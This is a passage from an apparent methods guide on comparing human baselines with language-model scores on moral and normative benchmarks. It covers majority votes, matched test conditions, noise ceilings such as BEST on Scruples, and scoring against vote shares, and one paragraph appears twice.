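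In adjudication, two people answer and a third settles the items on which they disagree, as in the human baseline for ScopeBench. If the first two are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the items, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on 42%. A third person who is equally accurate brings the overall accuracy to 49 + 0.7 × 42 = 78.4%, the same as a majority of three. An expert who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly raises it to 86.8%. Even a perfect adjudicator would reach only 91%, because she never sees the items that both people got wrong.

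The author could also report the best individual's score. But even if all five people have the same true accuracy of 70%, the highest of their scores on 100 items will average about 75% through luck. The person who got that score should average only 70% on new items. The best individual's score is therefore meaningful only if the author picks that person using one set of items and scores them on another.

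The table compares these scores for both versions of the example, along with the share of items that at least one person got right.

| Human score | Items equally hard (%) | Half easy, half misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Best of five individuals on 100 items | about 75 | about 74 |
| Two people, an equally able third settles disputes | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| Majority of five | 83.7 | 70.3 |
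| At least one of five right | 99.8 | 97.5 |

Real errors fall somewhere between the two columns, and authors can find out where only by looking at the individual answers. Hu and colleagues did this for eight proprietary models, which voted on 72 questions about when to respond to someone or hold back. The best single model was right on 66.7% of the questions and at least one model was right on 91.7%, but the vote was right on only 57.6%. On 21 questions, at least five models chose the same wrong option. With so few questions, the vote may have scored below the best model by chance, but it clearly did not bring the large gain that independent errors would have produced.

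Hu and colleagues report the annotators' average accuracy, which is 84.8% with the benchmark's eight skills weighted equally. On the same measure, their best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.7% on the full set, about level with the average annotator. A majority vote of the five annotators would score around 97% if their errors were independent, well ahead of the model. If their errors were mostly shared, the majority would score close to 85%, about the same as the model.

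Panel size can also distort comparisons between groups of people. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a panel of experts with a panel of junior researchers, both of which sorted research pitches into four grades of quality. After filtering, the juniors' majority vote was right on 40.8% of the pitches and the experts' on 39.7%. Both figures exclude pitches with tied votes, which include some of those that divided the panel most. The junior panel was also larger, and across repeated draws of junior panels the same size as the expert panel, the juniors' average fell to 36.1%.

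compares a panel of experts with a panel of junior researchers who sorted research pitches into four grades of quality. After filtering, the juniors' majority vote was right on 40.8% of the pitches and the experts' on 39.7%. But the junior panel was larger. When the researchers repeatedly drew junior panels of the experts' size, the juniors' average fell to 36.1%. Both figures also leave out pitches on which the vote was tied, and so some of those that divided the panel most.

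Using a majority vote to set the gold labels can also raise a model's score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with individual coders, because voting reduces the effect of each coder's quirks.

Sometimes people's answers should not be combined into one. On GAIN, the workers' agreement was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kawarada and colleagues concluded that a majority label would be inappropriate and compared the spread of the models' choices with the spread of people's. That seems right, since there is no rule or conflict-free norm to appeal to. They also take the low agreement as proof that the scenarios are real dilemmas, which is less certain. The attention checks make carelessness an unlikely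 cause, and three other crowdworkers rated the scenarios as fairly difficult dilemmas, at 3.83 out of 5 on average. But some workers may have disagreed because they did not know the trade, and experienced staff might have agreed more.

### What to report about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Little in its reporting fields for human baselines is specific to chemistry or biology, so developers of normative benchmarks can use them almost unchanged. Each field has a minimum and a fuller version.

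| Field | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the authors recruited them, with any likely bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, differences from the models' test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time spent on a typical question |

Authors without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard is for judging the reporting, not the test, so an author can earn full credit for an honest account of a poor baseline. Developers did not yet meet the standard in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against the whole standard and found that they included many of the details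 inconsistently and omitted a few altogether.

For a normative benchmark, authors should also report whether the people who answered belong to the community whose norms the items test, whether any of them helped set the gold labels, and whether a practice round removed people for disagreeing with those labels. They should publish every individual answer so that readers can compute the average, the majority and the agreement themselves.

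For the mug items, an adequate entry might read: "Forty office workers from four firms, none of whom set the labels, each answered all 100 items without practice. They had an hour, earned $20 and took 35 minutes on average. We excluded two others who failed attention checks. The average individual scored 71% (95% interval 68% to 74%), and the majority of all forty scored 78%." The two scores show that many of the errors were shared, because if forty people were each right 71% of the time and erred independently, their majority answer would almost always be right.

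## Giving people and models the same task

A reader of that entry would still need to know how the author tested the models. Suppose a model scores 60% on the same 100 mug items, 11 points below the average office worker. If the workers could think each item over while the model had to reply at once with a single letter, some of the 11-point gap may come from the test conditions rather than the model's grasp of office manners.

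### Conditions that should match

The table shows how each mismatch usually affects the gap, which is the human score minus the model's. A mismatch that raises the gap makes the model look worse. If a mismatch runs in the opposite direction from the one listed, its effect is also reversed.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Usual effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People get a two-page guide, the model one line | Raises it |
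| Examples | Only the model sees solved cases | Lowers it |
| Answer options | People choose between two options, the model among five | Raises it |
| Several answers | Only people may choose more than one | Depends on the scoring |
| Time | People have five seconds per item | Lowers it |
| Reference material | Only people may look up the rules | Raises it |
| Room to reason | The model must answer at once | Raises it |
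| Earlier exposure | The model's training data included the items | Lowers it |

People could choose several answers on SNIC. If any selection that includes the clean mug counts as correct, someone who ticks two of the three mugs at random has a 67% chance of being right, compared with 33% for ticking one. If only the clean mug on its own counts, someone who ticks it and adds a second mug to be safe is marked wrong.

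Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect human accuracy by varying them on the same questions about images. People scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards. They scored 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the lower human score and only 6 beat the higher one. The benefit of reading the question first also depended on viewing time. It was 5.2 points with unlimited time but only 1.8 points with 80 milliseconds.

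The number of options mattered about as much. On 192 of the items, people in the more generous condition scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original two to five. But guessing would score 50% with two options and only about 25% with the original ones. A common correction for guessing, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), gives 47% with two options and 44% with the original ones, so most of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The correction is rough because it assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, when they can often rule out an option without knowing the answer.

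### Performance and competence

A low score does not prove that an ability is missing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to machines. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they show on a particular occasion. For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but that may be just because they can't control their hands well.

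Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such obstacles task demands and distinguish them from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into stories adds a task demand, because reading stories is not part of arithmetic. In the mug items, a conflict between two norms would add difficulty, and requiring answers in a strict notation would add a task demand.

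In one problem Hu and Frank gave to models, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Models did better on such problems when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two answers than when the model had to write an answer. The difference tended to be largest for small models and those with little training. Part of it may be luck, since a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

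A model may also fail because it has too few internal steps to work out the answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a small experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps, it favoured "jars", and after more steps it switched to the correct "glow sticks".

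People face task demands too. If the office workers had only five seconds per item, a low score could mean they read slowly, so the author would be wrong to conclude from it that the norms were hard to apply.

### People with practice, models without

A comparison of people and language models on nested sentences shows how a mismatch in preparation can mislead. In a sentence that begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next verb must be singular ("interrupts") because its subject is the boy, although the other two nouns are plural. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did. But the people had completed 40 training trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples.

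Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, gave the language model Chinchilla a few correct sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None of these examples had the hardest structure or shared nouns or verbs with the test. On the hardest sentences, where guessing gives a 50% error rate, Chinchilla's error rate was 91.8% with no examples, 19.2% with two and 15.8% with eight. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, its error rate rose to 38.7%, still lower than people's error rate on the shallower sentences.

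The two sentences probably indicated what kind of text should follow, since they are hardly enough to teach English grammar. Lampinen notes that language models learn to imitate all sorts of internet writing, including hurried forum posts with grammatical mistakes, while people in a laboratory know that the experimenter wants correct answers.

Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people did not clearly beat chance when they first met the hardest sentences after training. They may have improved with repetition, but the evidence from 55 people with five encounters each is inconclusive. The tasks still differed, since people read Italian and looked for errors, while the model read English and chose the next verb. The result therefore removes the earlier evidence that such models were worse at grammar than people, but it doesn't prove that Chinchilla was better.

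In a later comparison, the conditions favoured the models. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and models questions about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People answered correctly 32.3% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did so 98% of the time. But people saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer. The models were given the whole sentence, along with solved examples of other sentence types. This design can show where people's comprehension fails, but people who could reread the sentence would probably score much higher.

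Amouyal and colleagues also found that, across seven kinds of difficult sentence, GPT-5 scored 65.6% with little reasoning and 88.9% with a lot. But reasoning made the smallest models worse, so an author can't assume that it helps every model.

### Two moral questions in one

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, includes a set of questions called "moral scenarios". Each question describes two acts, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay, and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The model must choose one of four letters, which stand for the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Models did badly, even though at least four of five people had agreed on each scenario.

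In 2023, Corey Morris split each question into two questions about one act each, and accuracy rose by 37%. Some rise was inevitable, because a model no longer had to judge both acts correctly to get a point. If its errors on the two acts are independent, a model that judges 73% of single acts correctly will get both right only 53% of the time. Going from 53% to 73% is a relative increase of about 37%, so the scoring change alone could explain the result if the reported figure is relative. If the figure means 37 percentage points, the scoring change can explain at most 25 of them.

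Morris also tested the answer format more directly, keeping both acts in the question but replacing the lettered combinations with short statements about each act. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single acts, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller model, regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost. If an answer still had to be right about both acts to count, this is good evidence that the lettered format caused much of the loss. Morris tried this on only these two models and called the work exploratory.

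The format also affected how models ranked. Among models with 13 billion parameters, one that scored below chance on the original questions narrowly beat the top scorer on those questions when both judged single acts. In a later test, Morris still found a large difference between the two formats in Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash. The difference had mostly disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash, especially when the model could reason first.

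The agreement among people concerns single acts, so it is not a human baseline for these questions, which involve pairs of acts. People who match each label 90% of the time would get both right on only about 81% of the pairs, and fewer if they sometimes picked the wrong letter by mistake.

### Familiar scenarios with a few words changed

Even on identical forms, a model may have an advantage from seeing published items during training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed the meaning of each by changing a few words. In one, someone who finds an expensive briefcase now tries to locate its key instead of its owner. Each of 374 people in the United States rated either the old or the new set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

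For each model, the table gives the correlation between its ratings and people's (1 is a perfect linear match) and the average change in its rating of a scenario after rewording. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average.

| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
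| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

For the briefcase, people's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.64 to 3.74. The researchers conclude that the models respond to similar wording and miss differences in meaning. This could be because a model trained on the original scenario, or many like it, may reproduce the usual judgment without accounting for the changed word. If so, the near-perfect match on the originals would be poor evidence of how the model judges a new case.

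Other explanations are possible. Most of the original acts are plainly good or plainly bad, so a model can reach a high correlation by telling the two apart. People's ratings of the new versions lie closer to the middle of the scale, where errors of the same size lower the correlation more. Some new versions, such as helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog, are also bizarre, and a model may treat them as misprints, although people and models were both told that odd wording was deliberate. The models' prompt also contained example scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged conventional answers, and none of the four models is current.

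A clearer test of familiarity would add new scenarios with ordinary meanings. If the models matched people on those but not on the twisted versions, the problem would be that they miss small changes. If they did badly on both, familiarity with the originals would be the better explanation.

### When the conditions should differ

Identical conditions are not always fair. Firestone points out that researchers who study rewards use water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults, because money does not reward a rodent. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers cannot apply human tests of sexism, racism and morality to models without adapting them.

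A researcher can excuse any failure by blaming the conditions, and Lampinen mentions the criticism that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable. Adapting the task can also favor one side. A researcher who rewrites the model's prompt twenty times but never revises the people's instructions compares the best of twenty drafts with a first draft. A forum owner who wants an automatic moderator also needs to know how well the model does with the prompt she will use, not how well it could do under ideal conditions.

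Researchers have argued over whether letter puzzles test the same ability in people and models. In these puzzles, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how people did about as well when the alphabet was scrambled, but GPT models did substantially worse. Defenders of the models replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf grant that people must count too, but argue that counting is a bigger obstacle for models, so the drop may not reflect poor reasoning by analogy. A sceptic could answer that coping with an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning flexibly.

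They disagree about whether counting is part of the skill, and benchmark authors can settle the equivalent question before they test anyone. If a benchmark is about applying a company's leave policy, finding the right clause in forty pages may well be part of the skill, but writing the answer in a special notation is not. The author can then adapt the notation for people and for models, but should give both the same forty pages. The author should also allow for slips by both. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's mistakes as slips while treating every model mistake as a lack of ability.

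A gap that remains after such adaptation is better evidence of a real difference. Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither poor visual acuity nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the failure.

### Piloting and varying the form

Before collecting the baseline, the author should give a few people and models the same form, including instructions, options and examples, using items that will not appear in the real test. People can say what confused them, and the models' written reasoning may show whether the models misread the question. The author can then correct the form for both groups at once.

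The main test should use several question forms, because any single form may favor either people or models. For the mug items, the answer could be a letter in one form and the mug's description in another, and a third form could use paraphrased scenes. Nobody should see the same item twice, so different people need different combinations of items and forms. Kang and colleagues prepared 96 versions of their session so that every item appeared under every condition.

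The author should then report the score on each form, along with any remaining differences in conditions, as McCaslin and colleagues ask. Suppose people score 71%, 73% and 70% on the three forms and the model scores 60%, 72% and 66%. People score higher on every form, but the gap ranges from 1 to 11 points, mostly because the model's score varies. An author who had used only the lettered form would have reported the largest gap.

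## Estimating the highest score the labels allow

People scored between 70% and 73% on the three forms of the mug test. If the gold labels come from votes, even a better reader could not expect to close the whole gap to 100%. When people disagree about an item and only a few of them vote on it, the label partly depends on who happened to vote. The noise ceiling is the highest score anyone can expect against the gold labels, given how much people disagree and how few of them vote on each item.

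### One item on which people disagree

Suppose an item has two possible answers, and 60% of the population would choose A. Five randomly chosen people answer it, and the majority's answer becomes the gold label. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them choose A are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the gold label is A 68.3% of the time and B 31.7% of the time.

The best strategy on such items is to always answer A, the population's majority view, because no predictor can know which five people the author asked. This strategy scores 68.3%, which is the noise ceiling.

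A random individual who was not among the five does worse. When she chooses A, which is 60% of the time, she matches 68.3% of the labels. When she chooses B, the other 40% of the time, she matches 31.7%. Her expected score is 0.6 × 68.3% + 0.4 × 31.7% = 53.7%, barely better than tossing a coin, even if she reads carefully and answers sincerely.

Adding annotators raises the ceiling, to 75.3% with eleven and about 98% with 101, because the label depends less on which annotators happen to be chosen. With unlimited annotators the label is always A, so always answering A scores 100%. A randomly chosen person still scores only 60%, because four people in ten hold the less popular view.

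### A mix of clear and disputed items

Suppose half of a benchmark's items divide people 60/40 and the other half 95/5. With five annotators, the gold label on a 95/5 item is the popular answer 99.9% of the time, and a randomly chosen person matches it 94.9% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, the ceiling is 84.1% and the average person scores 74.3%.

| Annotators per item | Noise ceiling (%) | Average individual (%) |
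|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 74.3 |
| 11 | 87.7 | 75.0 |
| Unlimited | 100.0 | 77.5 |

The ceiling is therefore higher than an average individual's score. A model that knows the most popular answer to every item can outscore the average person by almost ten points without reasoning any better. Nobody in this example has misread or misapplied anything, so scores of 74% for people and 78% for a model would not show that the task was hard for either. Scores could be modest without any failure of reasoning on any benchmark with plurality labels, including SNIC.

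A human score can even exceed the ceiling if the same people set the labels and supply the baseline. On a 60/40 item, each of the five annotators matches their own panel's majority 70.2% of the time on average, because their own vote counts toward it. Someone outside the panel matches it 53.7% of the time, and the ceiling is 68.3%. Five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 68.8% of the time.

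Benchmarks that collect ratings instead of choices have a noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach given the noise in the ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in photographs, and two people who rated the same photograph differed by at least one point 73.8% of the time. With about 7.4 ratings per photograph, even a perfect predictor of general opinion would be expected to have a correlation of only 0.74 with the average ratings. With 30 ratings per photograph, the standard formula gives a ceiling of about 0.91. The model in the study reached 0.26, well below even the 0.74 ceiling.

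### How BEST estimates the ceiling

In practice the author sees only the votes, not the 60/40 split behind them. Small samples tend to look more united than the population. On a 60/40 item, the majority among five voters has 70.2% of the votes on average. An author who treated the observed votes as the population's views would also conclude that every gold label was the popular answer and that the ceiling was 100%.

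In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) developed a way around this called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). Their main dataset contains 32,766 Reddit anecdotes, on which forum members vote to blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or to ask for more information. The median anecdote has eight votes. Some votes are nearly unanimous, but others are close. For an anecdote about a man who kept quiet about his friend's affair, seven people blamed the author and eight blamed the other party, so one changed vote would have reversed the gold label.

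BEST estimates the score of an imaginary oracle that knows what share of the community would give each answer but not how the actual voters voted. If the oracle has to give one answer, it gives the most popular one. The calculation has four steps.

1. Treat an item's votes as independent draws from the community, like balls from an urn whose proportions are unknown. The vote counts then follow a multinomial distribution.
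2. Use the vote counts on all the items to learn how divided the community usually is. Lourie and colleagues do this by fitting a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the vote shares vary from item to item.
3. Combine this general pattern with each item's own votes to get a range of plausible vote shares. If α stands for the fitted parameters and Y for the item's vote counts, the plausible shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + Y.
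4. Draw one set of plausible shares for every item, let the oracle answer from them, and score its answers against the real gold labels. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

Suppose the author of 100 two-way mug items has five votes on each, with the splits in the table below, and the two answers win equally often. A Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 2 for each answer fits these counts well. Using it is like adding two votes for each answer to every item. An item with four votes for A and one for B then counts as six to three, so the estimate of A's share is 67% instead of 80%.

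| Votes | Items | Chance that the label is the popular answer (%) | Expected match for a new person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 21 | 96 | 78 |
| 4 to 1 | 36 | 86 | 67 |
| 3 to 2 | 43 | 64 | 56 |
| All items | 100 | 78 | 64 |

The oracle matches a label whenever the label is the most popular answer, so the highest score the labels allow is an estimated 78%. A new person should score about 64%.

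Lourie and colleagues checked BEST on simulated votes, where they knew the oracle's true score. For accuracy, the estimate was off by 0.1% when the votes resembled those on the anecdotes, and by 1.1% when each item had only three votes. These simulations support the method if people vote independently, which is less certain on a forum. The researchers counted only direct replies to a post, and the page shows the reply form above the other comments, but people can still scroll down and read those comments before voting. If they copy what they read, the estimated ceiling will be too high. For example, if everyone in a community divided 60/40 copied the first commenter, the votes on each anecdote would be unanimous and BEST would put the ceiling near 100%, even though no reader of the anecdote could predict the outcome more than 60% of the time.

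### Scores on Scruples

Scruples also contains 10,000 "dilemmas", each of which pairs two short descriptions of actions. One pair is telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library, and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Five crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. (All five chose the library.)

The table gives the results on the test sets. The best models at the time were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

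| Macro F1 | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.707 | 0.846 |

These figures are macro F1, not accuracy. A label's F1 combines how often a predictor is right when it uses the label with the share of the label's items it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so "more information", which makes up about 2% of the judgments on the anecdotes, counts as much as "the other party", which makes up 54%.

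Macro F1 can be much lower than accuracy. One baseline used only the overall label frequencies and so gave every anecdote the same answer. Its macro F1 was 0.161, from which we can calculate an accuracy of about 67%. The human score of 0.490 and the ceiling of 0.707 are also macro F1 scores, so they are not the share of labels matched.

People score well below the ceiling on the anecdotes, but this does not show that they judge badly. In the mug example, a new person scored 14 points below the ceiling just by voting the way people in that population do. On the dilemmas, RoBERTa scored close to people, who were close to the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues vetted the crowdworkers who labeled the dilemmas partly by how well they agreed with one another, so these workers were probably more alike than members of the public.

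### Recent models on the same kind of anecdotes

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, gave Scruples anecdotes to four models from 2025 and tried ten ways of prompting each one.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt (%) | Accuracy, best prompt (%) | Weighted F1, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8 | 60.0 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 59.6 | 0.628 |
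| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 0.611 |

Weighted F1 counts each label in proportion to how common it is, so readers cannot compare 0.680 with the human score of 0.490 or the ceiling of 0.707. A better comparison is a strategy of always blaming the other party. If the sample has the same mix of labels as the original test set, that strategy would be right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than the best model, but its weighted F1 would be only about 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore using a good deal of information from the stories, even though its accuracy looks poor. Thomas and colleagues report neither a human score nor a ceiling, so we can't tell from their results how much models could still improve. The vote counts are public, so anyone could use BEST to compute a ceiling for accuracy.

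Some of the shortfall may come from instability in the models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that trivial edits to a post changed 7.5% of verdicts, roughly the rate expected from asking the same model twice. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. The noise ceiling doesn't account for this instability because it depends only on the labels.

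Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum agreed, which excluded most of the disputed cases. Their four models, which included GPT-5 mini, cleared the poster in 75% to 96% of verdicts. Switching only the gender of the poster or of the other party changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, more often in women's favour than in men's. Noise in the labels cannot explain these changes, because the researchers compared a model's verdicts with one another, not with the forum's.

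### How far to trust an estimated ceiling

The ceiling depends more on the estimation method when each item has fewer votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this with GoEmotions, a collection of texts that people labelled with emotions, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven categories, one public classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time.

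Inoshita estimated the lowest error that any classifier could reach. Taking the observed votes at face value gave 25.8%. A standard correction for the small number of votes gave 39.1%, and a version that tried to remove the annotators' slips gave 19.7%. Depending on which estimate is used, the same classifier has a lot of room for improvement or none. The only claim that held up in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

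Annotators' mistakes can distort any ceiling based on votes. If some of the 40% who choose B have misread the scene, the calculation counts their mistakes as disagreement. Inoshita compared collections of ironic and offensive texts and found that irony at first looked more ambiguous than offensiveness, but the lowest possible error was about 14% for both after a correction for such mistakes. Careless annotators therefore produce a ceiling that is too low, which makes models seem closer to the highest possible score than they are.

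Inoshita also objects that a single Dirichlet distribution, as in BEST, cannot represent a mix of near-unanimous and evenly split items. Lourie and colleagues had simulated a similar mix and found errors of only about 1%, so the objection may matter mainly when votes are scarce. An author with three votes per item should report a range of ceilings. Collecting more votes on a sample of the items would be better still.

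### Average person, panel or ceiling

In the earlier benchmark, half the items split 60/40 and half split 95/5, with five annotators per item. The average person scores 74.3%, the majority vote of five new people would score 78.2%, and the oracle scores 84.1%, which is the ceiling. A model that scores 80% is therefore more accurate than the average person and the five-person panel, but still below the ceiling.

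Lourie and colleagues recommend the human score as the target when a task is clear-cut and the BEST estimate when it is ambiguous, because human performance on an ambiguous task is "misleadingly low". This is good advice for someone who wants to know how much a model could still improve. It is less helpful to a forum owner deciding whether a model should replace one volunteer moderator or a panel of three, because the oracle is not one of the owner's options. The author can also measure human scores, whereas the ceiling depends on assumptions about how people vote.

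To judge how hard the items are for people, the author can compare people's actual score with the score the votes predict. If new people score 74% on this benchmark, the disagreement in the votes can account for how often they miss. If they score 65%, something else is also lowering their score. They may have had too little time, or they may come from a different community than the voters.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that when there is no objective answer, researchers should score a model against one person at a time and average the results, instead of using a majority vote. On a 60/40 item, answering A then earns 0.6 of a point and B earns 0.4. The highest possible score on the mixed benchmark becomes 77.5%, however many annotators each item has.

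Scoring against individual annotators instead of the majority can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model X gives the popular answer to every clear item and the unpopular answer to every disputed one. Model Y gives the popular answer to every disputed item but misses 30% of the clear ones. Against the majority of five annotators, Y scores 69.1% and X scores 65.8%. Against individuals, X scores 67.5% and Y scores 64.0%. Most people would probably prefer X as a moderator, since many users would have made the same mistakes. In a similar example from Resnick and colleagues, a model's failure to flag a comment seems worse if 90% of people would have flagged it than if 60% would.

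They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel that does as well as the model. The right-hand column of the earlier table can be used to estimate it, because the chance that one new person agrees with a panel's majority is the same whether the person or the panel sets the label. A single person matches another 71.3% of the time, a panel of three 73.7% and a panel of five 74.3%. A model that scores 74% against individuals therefore performs between a panel of three and a panel of five. Rater equivalence is easier to interpret than a bare percentage, and it specifies the human alternative to the model.

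### Scoring predicted vote shares

An author can also ask the model how the votes divide instead of asking for one answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the correct target for training is the distribution of annotators' answers, which a single label only approximates. Lourie and colleagues recommend something similar for testing when labels are ambiguous.

Their main measure is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to answers that people chose. Lower scores are better. On a 60/40 item, a prediction of 60/40 scores 0.67 and a prediction of 99/1 scores 1.85, although both favour the more popular answer and so have the same accuracy. Even the oracle scores above zero, so this measure has a noise ceiling too.

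On the anecdotes, the best model had a cross-entropy of 1.030, against an estimated limit of 0.742. Predicting the forum's overall percentages for every anecdote would score roughly 1.13, so the model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the limit. On the dilemmas, it scored 0.566 against a limit of 0.498. A constant 50/50 prediction scores 0.693, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap. This fits Lourie and colleagues' view that much of the difficulty of the anecdotes lies in following a complex story rather than in basic ethical judgment. They report no human cross-entropy because it is difficult to get people to state vote shares.

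In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 dilemmas adapted from the same forum, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They collected as many judgments from each model as from people and measured the difference between the two shares of "acceptable". The average difference was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel of several models. The models did well where people largely agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel, because the models often gave the same answer to a dilemma, usually "acceptable", nearly every time they were asked.

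Sampling noise accounts for some of this difference. If a model's true share and the community's were both 50%, two samples of 32 judgments would still differ by about 0.10 on average. The rest of the difference on split dilemmas arises because the model fails to reproduce human disagreement.

The overall averages are harder to interpret. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are spread almost evenly from complete agreement to an even split, so a program that reported 50% for every dilemma would be off by about 0.25 on average, the same as the GPT models. Its error would be small on the disputed dilemmas but large on the clear ones. An author who scores vote shares should therefore report results separately for clear and disputed items.

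How the author obtains the model's shares also matters. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), models asked to state the shares directly tend to repeat a few splits, such as 90/10 and 80/20. These shares may still show which items are more disputed. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore separately measures whether the model is less certain where people disagree more and how far its shares are from theirs. A model that predicts 95/5 for clear items and 80/20 for evenly split ones does well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

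### Whether the majority is right

A ceiling based on votes assumes that the majority is right. In the town where most people think landlords may turn away foreigners, the oracle answers "acceptable" and, with enough annotators, scores 100%. A resident who objects scores below the ceiling because she disagrees with most of the town, even if her moral reasoning is sound. Scoring against individual answers or vote shares gives her view some weight, but the standard is still the town's opinion.

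The ceiling limits how well anyone can predict the labels, but it doesn't measure whose judgment is better. Lourie and colleagues present Scruples as descriptive, meant to predict how a community judges, and warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. This answers the objection as long as researchers describe a high score as good prediction, not as good judgment.

The reply does not help when the label should follow from a stated rule. On Wason's abstract card task, the oracle would choose the popular but wrong answer, A and 4. Even labels that are mostly right can mislead. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, human labels are correct on 90% of items. A perfect classifier scores 90% against those labels, but so does a classifier that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeats every human error and makes as many new ones. Statistical models that infer a hidden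 true label from the annotators' answers need further assumptions about how people err. For items with a stated rule, it is better for the author to work out each answer from the rule. The ceiling is then 100%, except where the author has made a mistake.

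## Measuring the gap and checking whether the errors coincide

The office workers scored 71% on the hundred mug items and the model scored 60%, a gap of 11 points. Whether that gap is large depends partly on what someone would score by guessing.

### Guessing and the commonest answer

An accuracy of 60% is poor on questions with two possible answers but respectable on questions with six. Corrected for guessing, it is 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score with two options, 40% with three and 52% with six.

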